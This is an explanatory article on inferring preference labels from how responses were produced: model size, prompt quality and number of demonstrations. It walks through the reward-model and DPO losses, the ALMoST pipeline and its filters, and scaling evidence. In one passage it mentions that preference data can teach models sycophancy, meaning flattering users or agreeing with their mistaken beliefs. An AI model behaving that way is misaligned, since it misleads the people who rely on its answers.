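# Using model size, prompts and sampling setup as preference labels

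## Labelling a response by how it was produced

Preference data consists of comparisons used to train language models. Each comparison, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, with the better one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers train models on these pairs to make their answers more helpful, truthful or safe. Labelling is usually the expensive part, because a person or another model has to read both responses and pick one. A cheaper method infers the labels from how the responses were produced, assuming that the larger model, the better prompt or the greater number of worked examples gave the better answer.

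*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with a question about the consequences of using a public Wi-Fi network. Suppose a developer sends that question to two models of one family, one with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 7 billion. The larger model might explain that strangers on the network can intercept passwords, while the smaller one discusses the price of home broadband. The developer's script labels the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected without checking what either says. It would assign the same labels if the smaller model had given the useful warning and the larger one had gone off topic.

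A source label depends only on the configurations that produced the two responses, whereas a judged label comes from a person or model that has read both. A configuration is the model, prompt, demonstrations and sampling settings used to produce a response. A demonstration, or shot, is a worked example in the prompt for the model to follow, such as a sample question with a good answer.

The main sampling setting is temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next. The temperature $T$ governs how those scores become probabilities:

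$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At temperature $T=1$, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and in the limit of zero the model always takes the highest-scoring one. At any temperature above zero, the same configuration can give a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next.

### What training does with a pair

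The simplest way to train on good responses is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate them. Preference methods also use the rejected responses, which SFT leaves out. Most preference methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into the probability of winning a comparison. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

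A reward model is a model that estimates this score. Its training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. If the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores it two points below, the loss is about 2.13. Only the difference between the scores counts.

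Developers then traditionally use the reward model in reinforcement learning. The student, meaning the model in training, writes responses and learns to raise their scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that penalised problem, in which the best student is

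$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student before training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a score that comes from the student itself:

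$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The score is positive if the student has become more likely to write $y$ than the reference model is, and negative if it has become less likely. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score in place of $r_\phi$:

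$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is larger for pairs that the student currently ranks against the label. If the label is wrong and the rejected response is actually better, the step is therefore largest when the student already ranks the two correctly.

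Neither loss has a term for where the label came from, so source labels work with the same training code as any others. In the standard DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, both responses come from the same reference model and people then compare them. But a source label requires responses from two different configurations, because it is inferred from that difference.

### Cost and information

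A judge is any model that decides which response is better, either a reward model or a language model that writes a verdict. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup for a language model judge. The judge receives the user's instruction, the two responses and a rubric, then writes out its reasoning and picks the better response.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that a human comparison costs about $1 and sometimes more than $10, while a comparison by a model such as GPT-4o costs less than one cent. Human labels also require contracts, written instructions and weeks of waiting. Wang and colleagues add that these labels become outdated because they describe responses from models that newer ones have since surpassed.

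Even cheap labels can be expensive in bulk. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, estimate that GPT-4o annotation of the preference data for Tülu 3, a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, cost about $10,000. They avoided this expense by using model size as the label. The Tülu 3 data started from 271,000 prompts, so the annotation cost less than four cents a prompt. One human comparison per prompt, at a dollar each, would have cost $271,000.

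Some tasks allow a verified label, which comes from an automatic check. For a school mathematics problem with a known solution, a developer can sample many responses and pair one that reaches the right answer with one that does not. The check takes little compute, but someone must supply a reference answer or a test for every prompt. It also covers only the property it tests, so a clumsy explanation that ends in the right number passes.

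| Label | What it depends on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Both responses, as a person reads them | About $1 to over $10 a comparison |
| Model judge | Both responses, as the judge reads them | Under $0.01 a comparison |
| Verified | One checkable property of each response | A reference answer or test for each prompt |
| Source | The two configurations | Nothing beyond generating the responses |

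The types of label also differ in their errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while labels from models are consistent but biased. Source labels are consistent in that the same two configurations always get the same order, but that order may be wrong for a given pair of responses.

Developers can choose configurations that build a particular fault into the rejected response. In one recipe that Lambert describes, the developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the rule about the letter. The first poem becomes the chosen response to the full request, and the second becomes the rejected one. Wang and colleagues have a model alter the user's instruction slightly and write a good answer to the altered version. They then use that answer as the rejected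 response to the original instruction. When the configurations differ only in model size, the developer expects the smaller model's response to be worse but doesn't know in what way.

### Where the assumption came from

That expectation goes back to an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had contractors talk with two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest answer to each message. The researchers shuffled the positions of the answers and slowed the faster model to match the other, so that contractors could not identify the larger model by its speed. They collected about 6,000 comparisons among five models, from roughly 200 million to 52 billion parameters, all sampling at temperature 1. Each model's prompt contained the same 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful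 assistant, 4,600 words in all.

Larger models usually won. The 52-billion-parameter model beat the smallest in 84% of comparisons, the 3-billion one in 66%, and the 13-billion one in only 55%. Askell and colleagues also fitted Elo ratings, the single-number scores used in chess. These rose steadily with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed. They attributed the small gap between the two largest models to the contractors, who had brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, and did not conclude that the models were equally good.

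The evidence on prompts was weaker. Models prompted with all 14 conversations beat the same models prompted with only one in 56% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. The researchers said only that the shorter prompt seemed to hurt. Kim and colleagues inferred from these results, as a rule of thumb, that larger models and more demonstrations give better responses, but they warned that the rule is often wrong for individual responses.

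Other measurements in the same paper contradicted the simple ordering. Without the long prompt, larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones. On two programming tests, adding the prompt made the small models worse and the two largest better.

Askell and colleagues also trained on labels based on whether a human or a model wrote the text. They took pairs of Reddit comments, kept the more popular comment in each, and replaced the other with text from a 3-billion-parameter model, so the human comment was always the preferred one. A preference model (their term for a reward model) first trained on these pairs later did markedly better at HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a scene, than one first trained on pairs of human comments. It did somewhat better at comparing summaries, and results on ethics questions were mixed. The researchers suspected that practice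 at telling human text from machine text helped with HellaSwag because every wrong answer in that test is machine-written.

### The four premises

For source labels to teach a model what their users intend, four things have to be true:

1. The configurations differ in average quality, in the assumed order.
2. That order holds in enough of the individual pairs.
3. Training picks up the difference in quality and not some other difference between the sources.
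4. Whatever else training picks up does no harm.

The average order matters because a source label records only which configuration wrote which response. If the order is wrong, more data will not correct it. The right order also depends on what the developer means by quality. A developer who wanted less toxic text and ranked Anthropic's larger unprompted models above the smaller ones would have had the order backwards.

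A model that is better on average can still write the worse response in many individual pairs. The generator-level delta is the gap in average capability between the chosen model and the rejected model, and the sample-level delta is the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair. Suppose the larger model scores four points higher than the smaller on three prompts out of ten, and one point lower on the other seven. Its average is half a point higher, so the generator-level delta is positive, but the sample-level delta is negative in seven of the ten pairs, and their source labels are reversed. Because training uses the individual pairs, the training method has to tolerate both the share of reversed pairs and the size of the mistakes in them.

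The third premise is there because of what the loss rewards. Say that source A always supplies the chosen response and source B the rejected one, each sampling independently. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores that minimise the loss are

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_A(y\mid x)}{p_B(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that each source would write $y$, and $c(x)$ is any quantity that depends on the prompt alone. This is a score for how much a response resembles the work of A rather than B. Quality enters it only so far as A is more likely than B to write good answers, and a habit such as opening with a compliment enters in exactly the same way. Askell and colleagues guarded against this problem when they trained a model to recognise correct code. They threw out the human-written originals and compared only machine-written programs, so that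 the model could not pass by spotting the human author.

A student may well learn both better answers and the habits of the source that wrote them, which is why the fourth premise is needed. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label but is not what the training is meant to teach. Lambert names several that preference data can pass on to a model, including wordiness, formatting habits and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them rather than tell the truth. Extra headings may be a minor nuisance, but agreeing with a patient's mistaken belief about a medicine could be dangerous. Judged labels are open to the same biases, but a judge can at least pick the shorter response when the longer one is worse. Source labels always favour the chosen model's response, so if that model tends to write more, its longer responses win even when the extra length is padding.

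## ALMoST: ranking responses from five configurations

Kim and colleagues were the first to build a whole training procedure on these rules of thumb. They named their assistant ALMoST, for Aligned Language Model with Synthetic Training dataset. Most open assistants of early 2023 were trained on either human-written answers or the output of commercial models such as ChatGPT, and the researchers wanted to avoid both. They started from LLaMA, a family of Meta models trained only to continue text. Such a model needs a prompt that shows how an assistant behaves, so the demonstrations in the prompt strongly affect what it writes.

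ALMoST trains a reward model on the source labels, uses it to select answers for a smaller model to imitate, and then trains that smaller model with reinforcement learning to score higher. The smaller model never trains directly on the labelled pairs, so errors in the labels affect it through the reward model.

### Three rules and five configurations

Kim and colleagues took their rules about model size and number of demonstrations from the Anthropic experiment and added a third, that better demonstrations give better responses. A script can apply the first two rules by counting, but applying the third requires somebody to decide which demonstrations are better.

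The researchers used two sets. The HHH prompt (for helpful, honest and harmless) consists of conversations from the Anthropic experiment. Two of the researchers there had written them ad hoc, as Askell and colleagues explain, without tuning them against any test. The Faithful prompt consists of three conversations that Kim and colleagues wrote themselves, in which the assistant answers more fully and at greater length and takes care over the format. They combined the prompts with three sizes of LLaMA and fixed this order:

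| Rank | Parameters | Demonstrations | Shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 billion | Faithful | 3 |
| B | 30 billion | HHH | 5 |
| C | 13 billion | HHH | 3 |
| D | 7 billion | HHH | 3 |
| E | 7 billion | HHH | 1 |

Each configuration generates one response to every query. Ranking the five responses gives ten pairs, and the rules do not conflict in nine of them. For example, C and D differ only in model size, and D and E differ only in the number of shots.

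The exception is the top pair, A and B, which the three rules can't order. The two models are the same size, but A has better demonstrations and B has more of them, and the rules don't specify how many extra shots a better demonstration is worth. Kim and colleagues put A first, which amounts to a fourth rule that quality outweighs number. Their released code includes a later example with Llama 2 models that avoids the problem. It ranks a 13-billion-parameter model with three Faithful shots first, a 7-billion-parameter model with the same prompt second, and the 7-billion-parameter model with a single HHH shot last.

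### Does the order hold on average?

ALMoST compared each configuration with Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples from InstructGPT, a commercial OpenAI model. Each configuration and Alpaca-7B answered the 80 Vicuna questions, which cover general knowledge, writing, reasoning and other topics. GPT-4 scored both answers to each question from 1 to 10. Because GPT-4 tended to favour whichever answer came first, it judged each pair twice with the order reversed, giving 160 verdicts per configuration.

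| Configuration | ALMoST rank | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HHH, 1 shot | E | 12 | 15 | 133 |
| 7B, HHH, 3 shots | D | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 7B, HHH, 5 shots | Not used | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 13B, HHH, 3 shots | C | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 30B, HHH, 5 shots | B | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 7B, Faithful, 3 shots | Not used | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 13B, Faithful, 3 shots | Not used | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 30B, Faithful, 3 shots | A | 77 | 13 | 70 |

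Larger models win more often. This is clearest with the Faithful prompt, where only the size changes and wins rise from 52 to 59 to 77. With the HHH prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model also gets two more shots than the 13-billion-parameter model, so the increase from 17 wins to 39 may not be due to size alone. Size probably accounts for most of it, since the same two extra shots gave the 7-billion-parameter model only three more wins.

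The rule about shots has much less support. One shot and three shots tie at 12 wins, and the three-shot version lost one more comparison. Kim and colleagues describe the gains from extra demonstrations as real but relatively small, yet a rise from 12 to 15 wins in 160 verdicts on 80 questions could easily be chance. No measured difference in quality therefore supports the labels that put D above E.

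The choice of demonstrations mattered most. Replacing three HHH shots with three Faithful ones raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 12 wins to 52, a bigger gain than going from 7 to 30 billion parameters with the Faithful prompt. The smaller model with Faithful shots also had more wins than the 30-billion-parameter model with five HHH shots, which had 39. Ranking those two configurations by size or by number of shots would therefore get their average order wrong.

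ALMoST avoided this problem because its five configurations did not include the small model with the Faithful prompt. Their win counts were 77, 39, 17, 12 and 12, which match the fixed order except for the tie at the bottom. This is partly because of which configurations the researchers picked. Another five could easily have included a conflict that the same rules would resolve wrongly or not at all.

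The test is also indirect, because GPT-4 compared each configuration only with Alpaca and not with the other configurations. The Faithful prompt encourages longer answers, which a judge may reward for their length. Even A, which produced every top-ranked response, was only about level with Alpaca in quality.

### From 10,000 queries to 13,687 pairs

Kim and colleagues wrote ten example queries by hand and had a language model produce about 10,000 similar ones for the five configurations to answer. At ten pairs per query, these could have yielded about 100,000 labelled pairs, but the researchers kept only 13,687.

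They discarded so many because, as they acknowledged, the rules are often wrong for individual responses, and the resulting noise made the reward model's training unstable. They used two filters to remove the worst cases.

The heuristic filter starts with keywords. It removes responses that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It then checks length, because the researchers had noticed that better responses were usually longer and that a very short one was often a failed generation. Keeping only the pairs with a longer chosen response would have taught the reward model to prefer length, so they used a looser condition. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses in characters, a pair stays when

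$$\ell_w > \ell_l \quad\text{or}\quad \ell_w > M - \tfrac{S}{2}$$

where $M$ is the mean length of the five responses to that query and $S$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the five responses to a query are 900, 600, 500, 300 and 200 characters long. The mean is 500. The squared distances from it are 160,000, 10,000, 0, 40,000 and 90,000, which average 60,000, so the standard deviation is about 245. The cut-off is half a standard deviation (about 122) below the mean, or about 378 characters.

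Which pairs pass depends on who wrote what. If the lengths fell in the order of the ranking, with A writing 900 characters and E writing 200, every chosen response would be longer than its rejected one and all ten pairs would pass. Suppose instead that A writes 600 characters, B 300, C 900, D 200 and E 500. The chosen response is still the longer one in six pairs, and those pass at once. The other four depend on the cut-off:

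| Pair | Chosen length | Rejected length | Chosen above 378? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 600 | 900 | Yes | Kept |
| B over C | 300 | 900 | No | Removed |
| B over E | 300 | 500 | No | Removed |
| D over E | 200 | 500 | No | Removed |

A's 600-character answer can still win against a longer one, because 600 characters is not suspiciously short. The filter removes B's 300-character answer from two pairs but keeps it as the winner over D's 200-character answer, even if both answers are failures. It would also remove a short answer that was exactly right.

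The filter removes a pair only when the chosen response is the shorter one, so it can only raise the share of pairs in which the longer response is chosen. In this example, that share rises from six in ten to six in seven. Kim and colleagues say that the filter keeps the reward model from becoming biased towards length. The cut-off makes the bias weaker than the stricter rule would, but the filtered pairs still favour length more than the unfiltered ones do.

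The other filter is a separate reward model, which the researchers trained on pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites where users vote on answers. They kept a synthetic pair only if this model also scored the chosen response higher, and they never used its scores to reverse a label. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) classes the ALMoST reward model with those that learn from AI preferences, although the configurations determine which response is labeled as better.

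Because of this filter, the final pairs depend on both the source of each response and a model's evaluation, which must match the source-based label. Kim and colleagues count only ten seed queries and eight demonstrations as human contributions to their method. They leave out the StackExchange users whose votes were used to train the filter's model.

### How accurate the reward model was

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as a reward model on the surviving pairs and tested it on human preferences that Bai, Jones and colleagues had collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers had chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies. The reward model is right on a pair when it scores the crowdworker's choice higher.

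| How the better reply is chosen | Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 50.0% |
| Always the longer reply | None | 59.4% |
| Reward model, StackExchange votes | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Reward model, ALMoST pairs | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| Reward model, human labels, single-turn only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Reward model, all the human labels | 43,835 | 71.8% |

The best result here is that the synthetic pairs gave accuracy as high as a similar number of single-turn human comparisons from the same collection as the test. The test is also hard for source labels. Bai and colleagues gathered this part of their data almost entirely from one 52-billion-parameter model, so the two replies in a pair usually share both model size and prompt. A reward model that had learned only to tell LLaMA-30B from LLaMA-7B would have had little basis for choosing between them.

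Kim and colleagues point out that their reward model reaches 90% of the accuracy of one trained on the full human data, but guessing alone gets half the pairs right. Training on the synthetic pairs improves on guessing by 15.2 points, compared with 21.8 for the full human data, or about 70% as much. It improves on always picking the longer reply by 5.8 points, compared with 12.4, which is less than half as much. It also beats the StackExchange reward model by only 1.5 points.

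An accuracy between 60% and 70% is less poor than it sounds, because people often disagree about which reply is better. When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 pairs from the wider collection, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, although Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was unrepresentative. Even a much newer model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched only 68.1% of the human labels in two other public collections of chatbot comparisons, according to *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026).

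### What the filters contributed

Without the StackExchange filter, the reward model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.3%. The same table also lists 55.5% for the heuristic filter, which is worse than always choosing the longer reply and not far above guessing.

The layout leaves it unclear whether the 55.5% row removes both filters or only the heuristic one. Kim and colleagues write that excluding the heuristic filter lowers the result by about 10 points. This suggests a comparison with the full method, since the drop from 65.2% to 55.5% is 9.7 points and the drop from 63.3% is 7.8. Removing only the heuristic filter fits this comparison a little better, but they could also have removed both and measured the total loss.

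If the ablation is cumulative, the reward model scored 55.5% using source labels alone. If it is not, the StackExchange judge was still rejecting pairs for that score, and the table has no result for source labels alone. Either way, ranking the five configurations did not by itself produce a useful reward model.

The heuristic filter has a length condition but also removes responses by keyword. The ablation takes out both parts together, so it doesn't show that the length condition accounts for the whole recovery. Some of the gain may come from no longer rewarding a large model for answering "I don't know".

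### From reward model to assistant

Kim and colleagues next used the reward model to produce examples for imitation. Configuration A, the 30-billion-parameter model with the Faithful prompt, generated four responses to each query, and the reward model selected the highest-scoring one (best-of-4 sampling). A second prompted LLaMA simulated the user, but the researchers kept the conversations short and focused on single questions. They collected about 20,000 examples this way and used them for SFT on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

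ALMoST also trained the same kind of model on unselected examples to measure the effect of selection. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on selected responses over Alpaca in 54.3% of comparisons, against 40.0% for the model trained on unselected ones. This is good evidence that the reward model could pick better answers from a single source, where source labels can't distinguish them. The prompt made a bigger difference than selection. When the unselected examples came from the HHH prompt instead of the Faithful one, the figure fell to 15.0%.

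The last training step was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts a model in small steps towards higher-scoring responses. The researchers included the usual penalty for drifting from the SFT model, then tested the resulting model on two multiple-choice tests. The HHH test has 221 comparisons of a better and a worse response, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods.

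| 7-billion-parameter model | Training examples came from | HHH test | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2 | People | 52.0% | 24.2% |
| Alpaca | InstructGPT | 62.9% | 19.5% |
| ALMoST after SFT | LLaMA | 67.8% | 31.5% |
| ALMoST after PPO | LLaMA | 68.8% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 74.7% | 52.5% |
| ALMoST reward model | LLaMA | 76.0% | 54.8% |

ALMoST beat Alpaca and Dolly-v2 on both tests and lost to Vicuna, which was trained on 70,000 user-shared ChatGPT conversations. PPO clearly improved the TruthfulQA score. It raised the HHH score by one point, or about two questions, but the score on the honesty questions fell from 65.6% to 62.3%. Kim and colleagues explain that these questions mostly test whether a model admits uncertainty, whereas TruthfulQA tests whether it resists falsehoods.

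The reward model scored higher than the assistant trained with it, but well below the 86% that Bai and colleagues reported on the HHH test for reward models trained on human labels. Those models had up to 52 billion parameters, so the gap is not due to the labels alone.

People also compared the assistants' answers to the 80 Vicuna questions. Three workers on each test chose the more helpful, harmless and honest answer. They preferred ALMoST to Dolly-v2 58.8% of the time (58.5% in the paper's abstract) and to Alpaca 55.0% of the time. Against Vicuna, ALMoST won 25% of comparisons, tied 25% and lost half. The version after PPO beat the SFT version in 37.5% of comparisons, tied in 36.3% and lost in about 26%.

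Agreement among the workers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4 ranked the models similarly but rated Vicuna higher than the workers did. It also rated the 7-billion-parameter ALMoST above versions of Alpaca, Dolly-v2 and OpenAssistant with 12 or 13 billion parameters.

These comparisons support the procedure as a whole, but they provide less evidence about the labels, because the Faithful prompt, the two filters, best-of-4 selection and PPO also contributed to the final assistant's performance. The experiment on unselected examples suggests that the prompt alone accounts for much of the assistant's lead over a plain LLaMA.

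### Limits and later models

Kim and colleagues found that training their final model to be a better assistant made it worse at other things, an effect called an alignment tax. Its scores fell on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The researchers note that this effect is often seen in models below 10 billion parameters and may lessen with size. They also acknowledge that their evaluations focus on values such as helpfulness and leave out other abilities.

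Later models have overtaken ALMoST and every assistant it was compared with. ALMoST drew its responses from models that could barely hold a conversation without a prompt, which may explain why the demonstrations mattered more than model size. By 2025, Geng and colleagues could use two Qwen 2.5 models that already followed instructions, with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4o agreed with the size label on 80.5% of their pairs.

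## Does a larger model give better answers on average?

Geng and colleagues paired two Qwen 2.5 models from the same family and generation, so size was the main difference between them. Other developers may only have unrelated models, which makes "larger" ambiguous. It can mean having more parameters than another model in the same family or than a model from a different developer. People also use it loosely to mean "stronger", as ranked by benchmark scores. Those scores may be averaged over many subjects or measured on the kind of prompt in the preference data. The first premise is about average quality on the developer's own prompts, so only scores on that kind of prompt test it directly, though the other rankings are easier to obtain and can serve as substitutes.

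### Within one family

Models in a family usually share their training data and recipe, and a larger network trained in the same way predicts text more accurately. This normally carries over to the answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how many of the factual claims in long answers had evidence to support them. The results for the Qwen3 family on three tests were:

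| Model | FActScore | LongFact++ | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.7% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.4% | 51.7% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 65.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.1% | 75.2% | 37.1% |

Accuracy rises at 13 of the 15 steps from one size to the next. Both exceptions are between 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, every step up in size improves every score.

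Chakrabarti's title refers to a different result, which is that the error rate rises faster over a long answer when the model is larger. On LongFact++, the error rate of Qwen3-0.6B rises from 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end, while that of Qwen3-32B rises from 11% to roughly 28%. The larger model is still more accurate at the end, but the effect matters more when the models are close in accuracy. On FActScore, Qwen3-32B starts slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B and ends less accurate, although the margins of error are wide. Which model is more accurate could therefore depend on whether a developer asks for long or short answers.

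Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from four families and had between 1 billion and 241 billion parameters. For each pair of models within a family and each type of question, they counted the questions that only one of the two models got right. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the 10,434 comparisons. The smaller model won by five or more questions in 375 (3.6%). The rest were ties or narrow wins for the smaller model.

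A modest gap in size made little difference to the rate of clear reversals, which was still 3.3% when the larger model had at least twice the parameters. The rate fell to 1.4% (9 in 666) between the smallest and largest models of each family. Most of the questions were multiple choice, so these figures are only a rough guide to open-ended answers.

### Across families and subjects

Models from different families also differ in their training data, methods and release date, and any of these can outweigh size. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six chat models on seven benchmarks. The table gives each model's average and three of its individual scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems.

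| Model | IFEval | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.2% | 22.8% | 28.4% | 40.2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 67.9% | 15.0% | 41.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 40.5% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 52.9% | 15.4% | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 10.6% | 55.7% | 43.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 56.5% | 6.6% | 31.7% | 37.5% |

Gemma2-2B has the highest average, ahead of four models with two to four times its parameters. The larger model has the higher average in only six of the 14 pairs that differ in size, about what chance would give. (The two 7-billion-parameter models tie on size, so that pair is excluded.) The selection exaggerates the problem, because Curci and colleagues chose models of broadly similar ability, but a developer who picks generators from whatever is available could easily end up with a similar set. In the only pair from a single family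 and generation, Qwen1.5-7B averages 8.5 points higher than Qwen1.5-4B.

Ranking by average score avoids some of these mistakes, but it can still be wrong for a particular subject. Qwen2-1.5B is fourth on average but first on MATH-500. In another set of nine models that Curci and colleagues measured, OLMo2-1B beat Mistral-7B on average (51.3% to 44.4%) and on school mathematics (67.5% to 45.0%). On MBPP, a test of short Python programs, OLMo2-1B had the lowest score of the nine, at 22.6% against Mistral-7B's 39.3%. If a developer used the average to label these two models' answers to programming questions, most of the labels would probably be backwards.

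Benchmark scores also become less useful for ranking models once several models score close to 100%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests a partial remedy: a judge compares how two models reached the same correct answer. These comparisons cut the error in predicting the models' ability on harder questions to about a fifth of what it was with the saturated scores alone. The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it did not improve on those scores in four of ten periods. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underrated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

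### Mixture-of-experts models and reasoning time

The size of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can be measured in two ways, because the model contains many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. Its total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active, so it is far larger than an ordinary (dense) 4-billion-parameter model by total parameters but slightly smaller by active parameters.

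Saxena and colleagues report that the 4-billion-parameter dense model beat the MoE model by 66.4% to 62.4% on BLINK, a test of visual perception. Active parameters predict that result better than total parameters do, but using them for every comparison would not remove the reversals. Among pairs whose larger model had at least twice the active parameters, the smaller model still clearly won 2.9% of the time. Pairs of dense models account for 193 of the 375 reversals, so MoE models are not the main cause. The reversal rate is about 3.5% for pairs of dense models and 3.7% for pairs that include an MoE model.

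A small model can also overtake a larger one if it gets more time to reason. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with a model's training habits, such as writing code without comments or giving a deliberately wrong answer. Two Qwen3 models, each available in a version that reasons before answering and one that does not, scored as follows on the English questions:

| Qwen3 model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
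|---|---|---|
| 30 billion total, 3 billion active | 30.4 | 49.2 |
| 235 billion total, 22 billion active | 40.3 | 54.2 |

The larger model scores higher in both columns. But the small model with reasoning beats the large one without it by nearly nine points, so labeling by size would, on average, rank that pair in the wrong order.

More reasoning can also make answers worse, so it is not a safe substitute for size. On one category of the same test, question correction, reasoning cut the larger model's score from 34.8 to 5.9. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements, and then asks how many fruits there are. With five such statements, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% on its shortest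 attempts to 30% on its longest. *When Slower Isn't Truer* (2025) reports that reasoning models answered less truthfully than their chat counterparts when given misleading images. Reasoning effort should therefore be part of the configuration, and a size comparison is fair only when both models use the same setting.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is when performance falls as models grow. The best-known early example comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the test of common falsehoods that ALMoST used. The largest models in several families were generally the least truthful, and the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Lin and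 colleagues argued that a model trained to imitate web text reproduces popular misconceptions more faithfully as it gets better at imitation.

Two features of the test make the trend look worse than it would for most preference data. First, "No comment" counts as truthful. The larger models were more informative, though less truthful, so a developer who wanted informative answers might still have preferred theirs. Second, the researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. This selection is unlikely to explain the whole trend, since the larger models did better on questions with the same wording pattern that did not involve misconceptions.

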